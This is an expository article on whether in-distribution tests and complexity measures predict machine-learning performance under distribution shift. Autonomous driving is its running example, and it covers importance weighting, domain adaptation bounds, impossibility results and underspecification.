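# Generalization under distribution shift: whether in-distribution tests and complexity measures predict performance in deployment, with autonomous driving as the main case

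## What a held-out test measures and how deployment conditions differ

In machine learning, generalization is a trained model's performance on data outside its training set. Developers usually measure it by training the model on part of their data and counting its errors on the held-out rest. This count is a good guide to performance in deployment when the deployment data is similar, but often that data is different. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, cite a sepsis-risk model used in hundreds of US hospitals, which performed substantially worse there than its vendor had claimed.

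A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a system encounters in use. Researchers call the first distribution the *source* and the second the *target*. Test data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the source and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. Autonomous driving offers unusually varied evidence on how well ID tests predict OOD performance, because developers test similar systems on recordings, in simulators and on public roads.

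### Risk and the held-out estimate

A supervised model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$, such as a camera image, to an output, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Let $P$ be a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct outputs $(x, y)$, and let the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of $f$ is its expected loss:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right].$$

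With this loss, risk is the long-run error rate. Developers can't compute it because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate the risk from samples. The average loss on the training set is a poor estimate because training picks $f$ from a vast number of candidates for how well it fits those examples, and a large network can fit examples that contain nothing to learn. The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave every training image a random label. The network still reached zero training error, but it did no better than chance on new images. The *generalization gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

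Hence the usual division of the data into three parts. Developers fit the model's weights on the training set, choose between candidate models and settings on the validation set, and leave the test set alone until the end. Two conditions make the final score trustworthy: the test examples are independent draws from $P$, and the developers fixed $f$ before they looked at them. Each test loss is then a random draw whose expected value is exactly the risk, and the average closes in on the risk as the test set grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, gives the rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ test examples,

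$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{test}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. This overstates the likely error for models with low error rates; a model with a true error of 1% will usually score within 0.2 points of that. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or how it learned, which is why held-out testing has remained in use as the field's methods have changed.

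Both conditions fail more often than one might think. Developers look at test scores, adjust their models and test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that this can easily lead to overfitting the held-out set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives approximate sizes for the resulting error. If $k$ models are chosen without reference to the $n$ test examples, all the estimates are accurate to within roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, but a simple strategy that exploits earlier scores can bias the result by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 models and 10,000 examples, these errors are about 2 and 10 percentage points. The 10-point figure is a worst case, and the bounds are much tighter when the models resemble one another.

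Test sets for driving can also overlap with the training data. nuScenes, a widely used dataset of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, separates training from test data by time, not place, and its cars drove the same streets repeatedly. About 80% of its validation samples and 85% of its test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, according to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023). A model that draws the lanes and road edges around the car can therefore do well by recalling the place. When training and test streets were separate, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 100. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) documents the same problem in models that plan a car's path. After training on streets that overlapped with the test streets, these models correctly drew stretches of road that no camera could see.

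The nuScenes drives cover some 5 square kilometres, and the inflated test score would be a fair forecast for a car that never left that area. The forecast would be less certain than the sample count suggests, because frames from a car waiting at a junction are near copies of each other. The score does not estimate how well the car would perform anywhere else.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

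The source distribution is $P_S$ and the target distribution is $P_T$. A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the standard types of shift differ in which factor stays the same from source to target.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not: $P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$ and $P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. A camera that starts to blur also causes covariate shift.

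In *label shift*, the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs with that label stays the same, so $P_S(y) \neq P_T(y)$ and $P_S(x \mid y) = P_T(x \mid y)$. This is roughly what happens when a cyclist detector moves from a city with few cyclists to one with many.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P_S(y \mid x) \neq P_T(y \mid x)$. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City prohibits this unless a sign permits it. A planner that handles every red light in Los Angeles correctly has zero error on a Los Angeles test set of any size, but it will break the law at junctions in Manhattan that look the same.

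Real shifts tend to be mixtures. Hodge and colleagues list a US car imported to Britain among the causes of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout are different, but the correct side of the road also changes. Some definitions of concept shift are narrower. For concept shift, the taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) requires either $P(x)$ or $P(y)$ to stay fixed, so if the import changes both, it belongs to a residual class called "other shift". Defining concept shift more broadly, as any change in $P(y \mid x)$, is more convenient for driving, where the inputs practically always change too.

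Label shift and covariate shift are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a vague shape at dusk appears in 10% of images with a cyclist and 1% of images without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with the shape contains a cyclist is 9% if cyclists appear in 1% of all images, and 71% if they appear in 20%. Label shift therefore changes the probability that an ambiguous image contains a cyclist, while covariate shift does not. But either could increase the number of vague shapes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which credits the notion of covariate shift to Shimodaira (2000), notes that in its setting data alone cannot separate the two. Someone has to either assume one of them or collect labels.

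### New proportions and new inputs

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, or more formally, the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Covariate shift can change how often familiar inputs occur, introduce inputs outside the source distribution's support, or both. These two changes pose very different problems for prediction.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. It describes the data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. It uses the term subpopulation shift when every test domain also appears in training and only the weights differ, and domain generalization when the test domains are new. It adds that the distinction is not always clear, because a domain may appear in training at a very low frequency.

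A change of weights alone can reverse a comparison. Take two models and two kinds of scene, with the correct output for every scene the same throughout:

| | Model A error | Model B error |
|---|---|---|
| Dry daytime scenes | 1% | 1.2% |
| Rainy night scenes | 10% | 3% |
| Test mix, 99:1 | 1.09% | 1.22% |
| Deployment mix, 60:40 | 4.6% | 1.92% |

On the test mix, A has the lower error rate ($0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 10\% = 1.09\%$), but in deployment it makes more than twice as many errors as B. B becomes the better model once rainy nights exceed about 2.8% of scenes. The 1.09% is A's true risk on the source distribution, so the test is not statistically at fault. On 10,000 test scenes, the expected counts are 109 errors for A and 122 for B, a difference small enough to be chance. The important difference, 10 errors against 3, comes from only the 100 rainy-night scenes.

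If we know the error rate in each condition and the new mix of conditions, we can compute the target risk without new labels. More generally, we can weight each test error by the *density ratio* $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which is how many times more likely an input is under the target than under the source. Here the ratio is 40 for rainy nights and about 0.6 for dry days, and the weighting raises the estimated error from 1.09% to 4.6%.

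Suppose the target includes snow and the source contains none. The ratio then has a zero in its denominator, and there are no test errors in snow to reweight. A and B could agree on every scene in the source and still behave quite differently in snow. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between source and target labelling, also becomes arbitrary in this case. The source distribution determines $P_S(y \mid x)$ only on its support, so any value may be assigned elsewhere. They instead pair each target input with nearby source inputs and compare the labels within the pairs. This gives a definite number, but it depends on how "nearby" is defined.

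Cai and colleagues split a performance drop along these lines. Let $R_S(x)$ and $R_T(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ under the source's and the target's labelling, and let $C$ be a distribution concentrated on inputs common in both. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{T}[R_T] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[R_S] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{C}[R_S] - \mathbb{E}_{S}[R_S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{C}[R_T - R_S] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{T}[R_T] - \mathbb{E}_{C}[R_T]\big).$$

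The terms measure, in order, a larger share of hard but familiar inputs, a changed relation between inputs and outputs, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. With their preferred choice of $C$, model A's rise of 3.51 points divides into 0.14, zero and 3.37, so almost all of it comes from scenes that the source hardly contained. The method needs some labelled target data, so it explains a drop in performance after the fact rather than forecasting it.

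The effect of a distribution shift depends on the task as well as the data, and some shifts cause no drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a model on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, to recognize which of nine kinds of object were in view. About half the training images were taken in daytime. Accuracy was 87.1% on test images with the same mix and 89.7% on images taken only outside daytime hours. In a shift from New York to California, accuracy fell by one point, from 87.9% to 86.9%. Earlier work had found worse results after dark on harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each object. Koh and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their task is easier, since tail lights are enough to reveal a car.

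### Driving systems and their tests

A conventional driving system works in stages. *Perception* turns camera, radar or laser data into a description of the lanes and road users, and *planning* uses that description to choose a path. End-to-end systems learn the whole mapping from sensors to path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of them still keep intermediate structure, such as maps and objects, inside the learned model.

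The main way to train a planner is *imitation learning*, in which it learns to copy recorded expert driving. This causes a distribution shift even without new cities or weather, because the recordings show only the situations that experts get into. A planner that steers slightly wide ends up off centre, where experts seldom were. It errs more there, so it drifts further. Guan and colleagues describe the planner as producing its own distribution of situations, even on the roads where it trained.

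Whether a test can detect this depends on its design. An *open-loop test* compares the planner's output with a recording, and the output doesn't affect what comes next. Such a test is quick to run and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other traffic or recovery from a mistake. For a planner trained by imitation, it is also an in-distribution test almost by definition, since every input comes from a situation that the expert reached. In a *closed-loop test*, the planner drives and its actions affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes hours per model in a common simulator and that results vary a good deal between runs. Conditions in a simulator also differ from those on real roads. Some tests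 combine the two designs. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the car drives through simulated views while the other vehicles replay recorded paths and so never react to it.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and mentions limits of environment, geography and time of day. Only a "level 5" system, which can drive everywhere, has an unlimited ODD, according to the summary of an international standard in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. An ODD lists conditions but not how often each occurs, so the 99:1 and 60:40 mixes above could both fall within the same ODD. The ODD also differs from what the model has learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside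 the ODD. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the ODD but still, in effect, new to the model. The detector may also have failed to learn some other sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

### Four uses of a predictor

Here, a predictor is anything computed before deployment to forecast performance afterwards. The obvious example is held-out accuracy. Other predictors include *complexity measures*, which are numbers computed from a trained model and its training data, such as the size of the model's weights. Whether a predictor works depends on what it is used for, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from confusing different uses.

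Someone choosing between models only needs to rank them correctly. The usual measure of how well two rankings agree is the *Kendall rank correlation*, which is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For A and B above, the correlation between held-out error and deployment error is −1. A predictor that overestimates every model's error by 20 points still ranks the models correctly.

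Complexity measures are mostly meant to predict the generalization gap, or the OOD gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on shifted data. A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time both in training and on the road has no gap, but it is too inaccurate to drive. If every model under comparison fits its training data perfectly, the gap equals the test error, so a small gap does mean a low error.

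Estimating absolute accuracy is more demanding than ranking models, because the number itself has to be right. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a thesis, likewise treats numerical precision as critical for high-stakes applications and less important where only relative performance counts. Even an estimate accurate to within one point for every model, which would be excellent for most purposes, could not separate A from B on the test mix, where they differ by 0.13.

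Bounding rare harm is another separate task. An error rate counts a misread parking sign and an unseen child as one mistake each. If B's errors on rainy nights were missed pedestrians and A's were misread signs, A might be the safer car on the 60:40 mix despite making more than twice as many mistakes. The events that matter most may also be missing from the test set, and a strong correlation across many models does not limit how often any one of them will cause such an event.

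## Theory: bounding error on a shifted distribution

Any guarantee about performance in deployment requires an assumption about the target distribution. The easiest case is covariate shift with a known density ratio, because held-out source data weighted by that ratio give an unbiased estimate of the target risk.

### Importance weighting

Let $r(x)$ be a model's expected loss at input $x$, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Multiplying and dividing by $P_S(x)$ gives

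$$R_{P_T}(f) = \sum_x P_T(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\left[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The target risk is therefore the source risk with each loss weighted by the density ratio $w(x)$. This is *importance weighting*, the calculation that raised model A's estimated error from 1.09% to 4.6% in the previous section. Shimodaira (2000) proposed using the same weights in training. With plenty of data, weighted training helps only if the model is too simple to represent the true relation between inputs and outputs.

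The derivation fails where $P_S(x) = 0$ but $P_T(x) > 0$. Suppose 5% of deployment scenes have snow, which the source lacks, and the other 95% keep the 60:40 mix. In the weighted test, A's errors on the snow-free scenes amount to 4.37% of all deployment scenes. Errors on snow scenes could add 0 to 5 percentage points, so A's target risk is between 4.37% and 9.37%.

Overlapping support does not make the estimate precise, either. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the weights have mean 1 and variance $\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w^2] - 1$, which grows quickly as the target concentrates on inputs that are rare in the source. For the shift from 99:1 to 60:40, the weights of about 0.61 and 40 give

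$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w^2] = 0.99 \times 0.606^2 + 0.01 \times 40^2 \approx 16.36.$$

Dividing the number of test examples by this figure gives the *effective sample size*, a common rule of thumb. By this rule, the 10,000 test scenes carry about as much information about the target as 611 scenes drawn from it. The rule assumes that errors are unrelated to the weights, which is optimistic for model A, whose errors are most frequent in the heavily weighted scenes. Model A's weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, about the same as 270 labelled target scenes would give. With 10,000 labelled target scenes, the standard error would be 0.2 points.

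Weighting loosens guaranteed bounds even more. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest value a weighted loss can take, here 40, so the margin of 1.2 points in the previous section becomes 49 points. Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that depends mainly on the mean squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[w^2]$. It gives a margin of 10.7 points here, still more than twice A's true error rate. They also prove a lower bound that grows with the mean squared weight, so a better proof could not remove this dependence.

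With continuous inputs, the weights can be unbounded. Cortes and colleagues take a bell-shaped source with standard deviation 1 and a target with the same centre and standard deviation 10. Every target input is possible under the source, but a source sample contains very few inputs far from the centre, and their weights are so large that they dominate the weighted error. In a related two-dimensional simulation, a classifier trained with importance weights still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples when the source's spread was 0.3 times the target's, but it learned quickly when the ratio was 0.75.

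All this assumes the weights are known. Weather records can supply the share of rainy nights in a new city, but no record shows how much more likely a particular camera image is in Boston than in Singapore.

### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid density ratios by measuring only those differences between source and target that matter to the models under consideration. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of models with yes-or-no outputs, such as all possible weight settings of one network. Then every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

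$$R_{P_T}(f) \le R_{P_S}(f) + D + \lambda,$$

$$D = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\Pr_{P_S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{P_T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left(R_{P_S}(h) + R_{P_T}(h)\right).$$

A held-out test estimates the source error $R_{P_S}(f)$. The divergence $D$ is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two models in the class disagree. (It is half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence.) The best joint model $h^*$ is the single model with the lowest total error on the two distributions, and the last term, $\lambda$, is that total.

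The bound holds because $f$ can be wrong on the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or where $f$ and $h^*$ disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most $D$ higher than on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of $f$ is therefore at most the sum of its source error, the source and target errors of $h^*$, and $D$.

Disagreement does not involve correct labels, so unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate $D$. One approach is to train a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. The number of inputs needed depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound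 adds 0.68 for sampling error at 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this leaves little room for a useful result, and modern networks have far larger VC dimensions.

The bound for model A would be loose even if we knew $D$ exactly. If the class contains two models that disagree on every rainy-night scene and agree on all others, they disagree on 1% of source scenes and 40% of target scenes, so $D$ is at least 0.39. The bound on A's target error is then at least 40%, even before adding $\lambda$, while its true target error is 4.6%. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) report in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* that Vedantam and colleagues (2021) found the theory of limited use for predicting out-of-distribution performance.

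Estimating $\lambda$ is different because it requires target labels. Developers with enough of those could measure the model's target error directly and would not need the bound. For example, the rules on turning right at a red light differ between Los Angeles and New York. Suppose that images from the two cities have the same distribution, and that 5% of them show such a light. Then $D$ is zero, but any single model is wrong at these lights in one city or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 5%. Unlabelled images from New York would not reveal the difference in rules.

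Trying to reduce $D$ can make matters worse. Domain-adversarial training adjusts a network's internal features until a second network can no longer use them to tell source from target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an input's origin may be relevant to its label, and that making two distributions look alike cannot create labels where the source has none. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that reweighting the source to resemble the target can increase $\lambda$ by any amount, and the increase would go unnoticed because $\lambda$ is unobservable.

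Recent work has tightened the bound without removing this obstacle. Suppose there is no shift and the best model in the class has an error rate of 4%. Then $\lambda$ is 8%, and the bound on the error rate of an equally good trained model is 12%. Stavropoulos lowers this to 8% with a training objective that limits how often the trained model can disagree with each model $h$ in the class to about $h$'s error rate on the source. Chen and Xia derive a bound whose covariate-shift and concept-shift terms can both be estimated from samples, but estimating the concept-shift term requires comparing source labels with target labels.

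### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

The bound guarantees success when both $D$ and $\lambda$ are small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm given labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee success with only one of these conditions. Even if covariate shift holds and $D$ is arbitrarily small, there are distributions where, for any algorithm and any amount of data, some labelling of the target gives an error rate of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The same is true if $\lambda$ is small and $D$ is not.

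A small $D$ is not enough, as the following example illustrates. Suppose the source consists of the odd-numbered points in a long row of evenly spaced points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. The models are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, which contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so $D$ is tiny.

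Suppose the even points either all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point occurs in both source and target, so none can change its label. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. Any classifier it produces has target error rates that add up to 100% across the two cases, so one of them is at least 50%. More data would not help, because it would only add odd points labeled 0 and unlabeled even points.

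The same problem would arise with slight overlap, where the source gives each even point a tiny probability. A sample of realistic size would still contain hardly any even points, and the importance weights for those points would exist but be enormous.

Even moderate weights can be a problem if they are unknown. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner (2012) for cases where the source gives each relevant set of inputs at least half the probability that the target does, $D$ is zero, and some model in the class is perfect on the target. Even then, the VC dimension puts no limit on the number of examples required. For example, suppose half of a million inputs have the label "yes" and half "no", and the class contains only the models "always yes" and "always no". The source is uniform over all the inputs, and the target is uniform over the inputs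 with one of the two labels. The weights are all 0 or 2, and anyone who knew them would need only a few labelled source examples. Without them, the algorithm has to find inputs that occur in both samples, and with 100 examples from each distribution there will probably be none.

Reweighting the training data can also increase the target error, as another example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows. The source data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target covers only 0.9 to 1. Ordinary training picks the threshold at 0.7, which outputs 0 on the entire target, while weighted training picks a threshold that outputs 1 there. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels match the source labels, but raises it from zero to 100% if a concept shift has made the target labels all 0. The unlabelled data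 are identical in the two cases, so methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data can't distinguish them either.

### Abstaining and testing for shift

The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must give an answer for every target input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain. The learner uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to produce a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. Two rates must be small: the share of target inputs that it accepts and gets wrong, and the share of *source* inputs that it rejects. No general limit on target rejections is possible, because the learner may be right to reject every input from a target that is all snow. But the rejection rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities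 that the two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0.39 between the 99:1 and 60:40 mixes.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts by training an ordinary classifier. It then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many target inputs, and it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining target inputs until it finds no such classifier. If the true labelling belongs to the class and is the same in source and target, the trained classifier can then be wrong on only a few accepted target inputs. This is because the trained classifier fits the training data perfectly, and so agrees with the true labelling there. If the two disagreed on many accepted target inputs, the true labelling would meet the search criteria, and the search would not have stopped. In the example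 of the odd and even points, if the class contains both possible labellings, Rejectron rejects the whole target.

Even with a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples from each distribution, Rejectron guarantees only that it rejects at most 11% of the source and makes errors on at most 22% of the target, at 95% confidence. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these bounds shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ is the VC dimension and $n$ the number of examples, while ordinary learning without shift or noise achieves $v/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the square root in general. With noise, so that even the best model has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

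In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require the learner to accept or reject the target as a whole. If it accepts, it must return a classifier with low target error. It must accept with high probability when source and target inputs have the same distribution. Part of the motivation is speed, because all known algorithms for computing divergences like $D$ take exponential time even for halfspaces, which are rules that divide the input space with a single flat boundary.

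Their general method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of a few input coordinates. If the source and target moments differ, it rejects. If they match, it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training data and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works for any function that always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the source. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough of these match, that average is also small on the target, even if the two distributions differ in other ways.

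Such a test may also reject a harmless shift, because it is guaranteed to accept only when the distributions are the same. It examines only inputs, so it cannot detect the New York rule about red lights. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that when no model fits both distributions perfectly, the guaranteed error must still grow in proportion to $\lambda$.

Abstaining on single inputs is computationally equivalent to accepting or rejecting a whole target if we assume nothing about the source distribution, even though it looks much harder. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. A test that rejects a target has detected some difference, possibly faint, between source and target. Their method amplifies such differences until it has isolated the regions that consist almost entirely of target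 inputs, and it abstains only there. The equivalence also implies that, even for halfspaces, an efficient algorithm that assumes nothing about the source would solve a learning problem that researchers have long believed intractable. Efficient methods therefore need either assumptions about the source or extra information. For halfspaces, it is enough to let the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

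Progress has been fast under assumptions about the source distribution, such as that it is bell-shaped or uniform. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster abstaining learners for several standard classes. The guarantee is still weak when labels are noisy, because it divides the source errors of the best joint model and the best source model by the permitted rejection rate. If each of these errors is 1%, the joint model's target error is also 1%, and the learner may reject 5% of the source, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most $1\% + (1\% + 1\%)/0.05 = 41\%$.

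*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient guarantees for neural networks. The guarantees require no assumptions about the target inputs, but extreme inputs must be rare in the source and labels must not be too extreme in either distribution. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the desired precision. For more general networks, the bound on running time grows exponentially with precision and doubly exponentially with the number of layers, which rules out the deep networks used in driving.

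## Theory: what training data and weights leave undetermined

The guarantees in the previous section all use some information about the target, such as a density ratio or unlabelled inputs. Complexity measures use none, and lower values are supposed to correlate with smaller generalization gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compare more than 40 such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

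### The main families of measures

Take a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, one per layer. Let $w$ be the list of all its weights and $\hat R(w)$ its average loss on the $n$ training examples.

| Family | Typical formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Size | number of entries in $w$ | how many weights the network has |
| Norm | $\sum_i \lVert W_i\rVert_F^2$ | sum of all squared weights |
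| Normalized margin | $\prod_i \lVert W_i\rVert_2^2 \,/\, \gamma^2$ | sensitivity of the scores, relative to the margin $\gamma$ |
| Sharpness | $\max_{\lVert\beta\rVert\le\rho}\hat R(w+\beta)-\hat R(w)$ | largest rise in training loss when the weights move by at most $\rho$ |
| PAC-Bayes | $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/(4\sigma^2)$ | distance from a reference point $w_0$, relative to the noise $\sigma$ that the weights tolerate |

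The number of weights matters in theory because it limits the VC dimension. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged, the VC dimension is at most roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, times a logarithm. This limit is the same whether a network is trained on real or random labels. The error bounds it gives are also extremely loose. Jiang and colleagues derive one for image classifiers that contains a factor of 4,000 times the number of classes, so with ten classes and 50,000 training images the bound on the error rate is above 17,800%.

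The margin of an example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the 10th percentile of the training margins, so that a few odd examples do not determine it. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any answer, so the margin needs normalizing. The spectral norm $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, and the product of these norms over all layers limits how quickly the scores can change as the input changes.

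Sharpness has a similar scaling problem. Multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output the same but changes the sharpness. In response, researchers proposed normalized versions, which Zhang and Louis (2025) describe in *Position*. PAC-Bayes measures combine sharpness with a norm. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that rescaling often lowers one while raising the other, so the combination is more stable than sharpness alone.

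A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized network, whose weights come from a distribution $Q$ that may depend on the training data. A second distribution $P$ must not depend on them. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[R_{P_S}(v)] \le \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\hat R(v)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If $Q$ adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the trained weights $w$, and $P$ adds the same noise to the initial weights $w_0$, the divergence equals $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Jiang and colleagues use the largest $\sigma$ that keeps the expected training error within 10%. A flat minimum allows more noise and so gives a smaller bound.

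### Two models that the source data cannot rank

Bounds from complexity measures usually take the form

$$R_{P_S}(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\mu/n},$$

where $\mu$ is the measure. The training examples must be independent draws from $P_S$, and the bound limits the error on $P_S$. The target distribution $P_T$ does not appear. A given model therefore has the same value of $\mu$ whether its developers deploy it in Los Angeles or in New York.

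A complexity measure could still rank models correctly after a shift if the models with low values happened to perform best, but nothing guarantees this. For example, a linear model with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, outputs the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$, and in the training data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Here $x_1$ might measure how octagonal a road sign is and $x_2$ how red it is, in a region where stop signs are the only red signs.

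The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give every training input the same score, so they have the same margins and perfect accuracy. Both have norm 1. Their sharpness is equal because the training loss depends only on $w_1+w_2$. Their PAC-Bayes measures are also equal if $w_0=0$. Both score 100% on held-out source data.

Now suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ become independent, each with the same distribution as before, symmetric about zero. The labelling rule is unchanged, so this is covariate shift. The weights $(1,0)$ still score 100%, but $(0,1)$ score 50%. This is a simple case of underspecification, in which several models fit the training data but behave differently on other data.

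A measure that breaks the tie may not pick the best model. The weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ also give every training input the same score, and their norm is 0.71, so a norm-based measure ranks them first. After the shift, their accuracy is 75%, because they are right when $x_2$ has the same sign as $x_1$ or is smaller in absolute value.

### When the better model on the source is worse on the target

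A few training examples with $x_1\neq x_2$ would have separated the models above, but under concept shift no amount of source data can determine which model will do better after the shift. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let each feature equal $y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. One model uses only the first feature, with weights $(1,0)$. The other uses both features, with weights $(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$. Both weight vectors have norm 1.

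The margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for both models. Its mean is 1 for the first model and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for the second, because averaging two features cancels some of the noise. The accuracy is the probability that the margin is positive, which is 84.1% for one feature and 92.1% for both. Held-out accuracy and average margin are both higher for the second model, which is the better model on the source.

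If the second feature then becomes $-y$ plus noise, its signal cancels the first feature's in the two-feature model, whose accuracy drops to 50%. The one-feature model stays at 84.1%. The probability that the input $(1,2)$ has the label $1$ falls from 99.8% in the source to 11.9% in the target.

The ranking can change without a complete reversal. If the second feature keeps a share $c$ of its signal, so that it equals $cy$ plus noise, the mean margin of the two-feature model is $(1+c)/\sqrt2$, which is below 1 when $c$ is below 0.41. If the second feature becomes pure noise, the two-feature model scores 76.0%.

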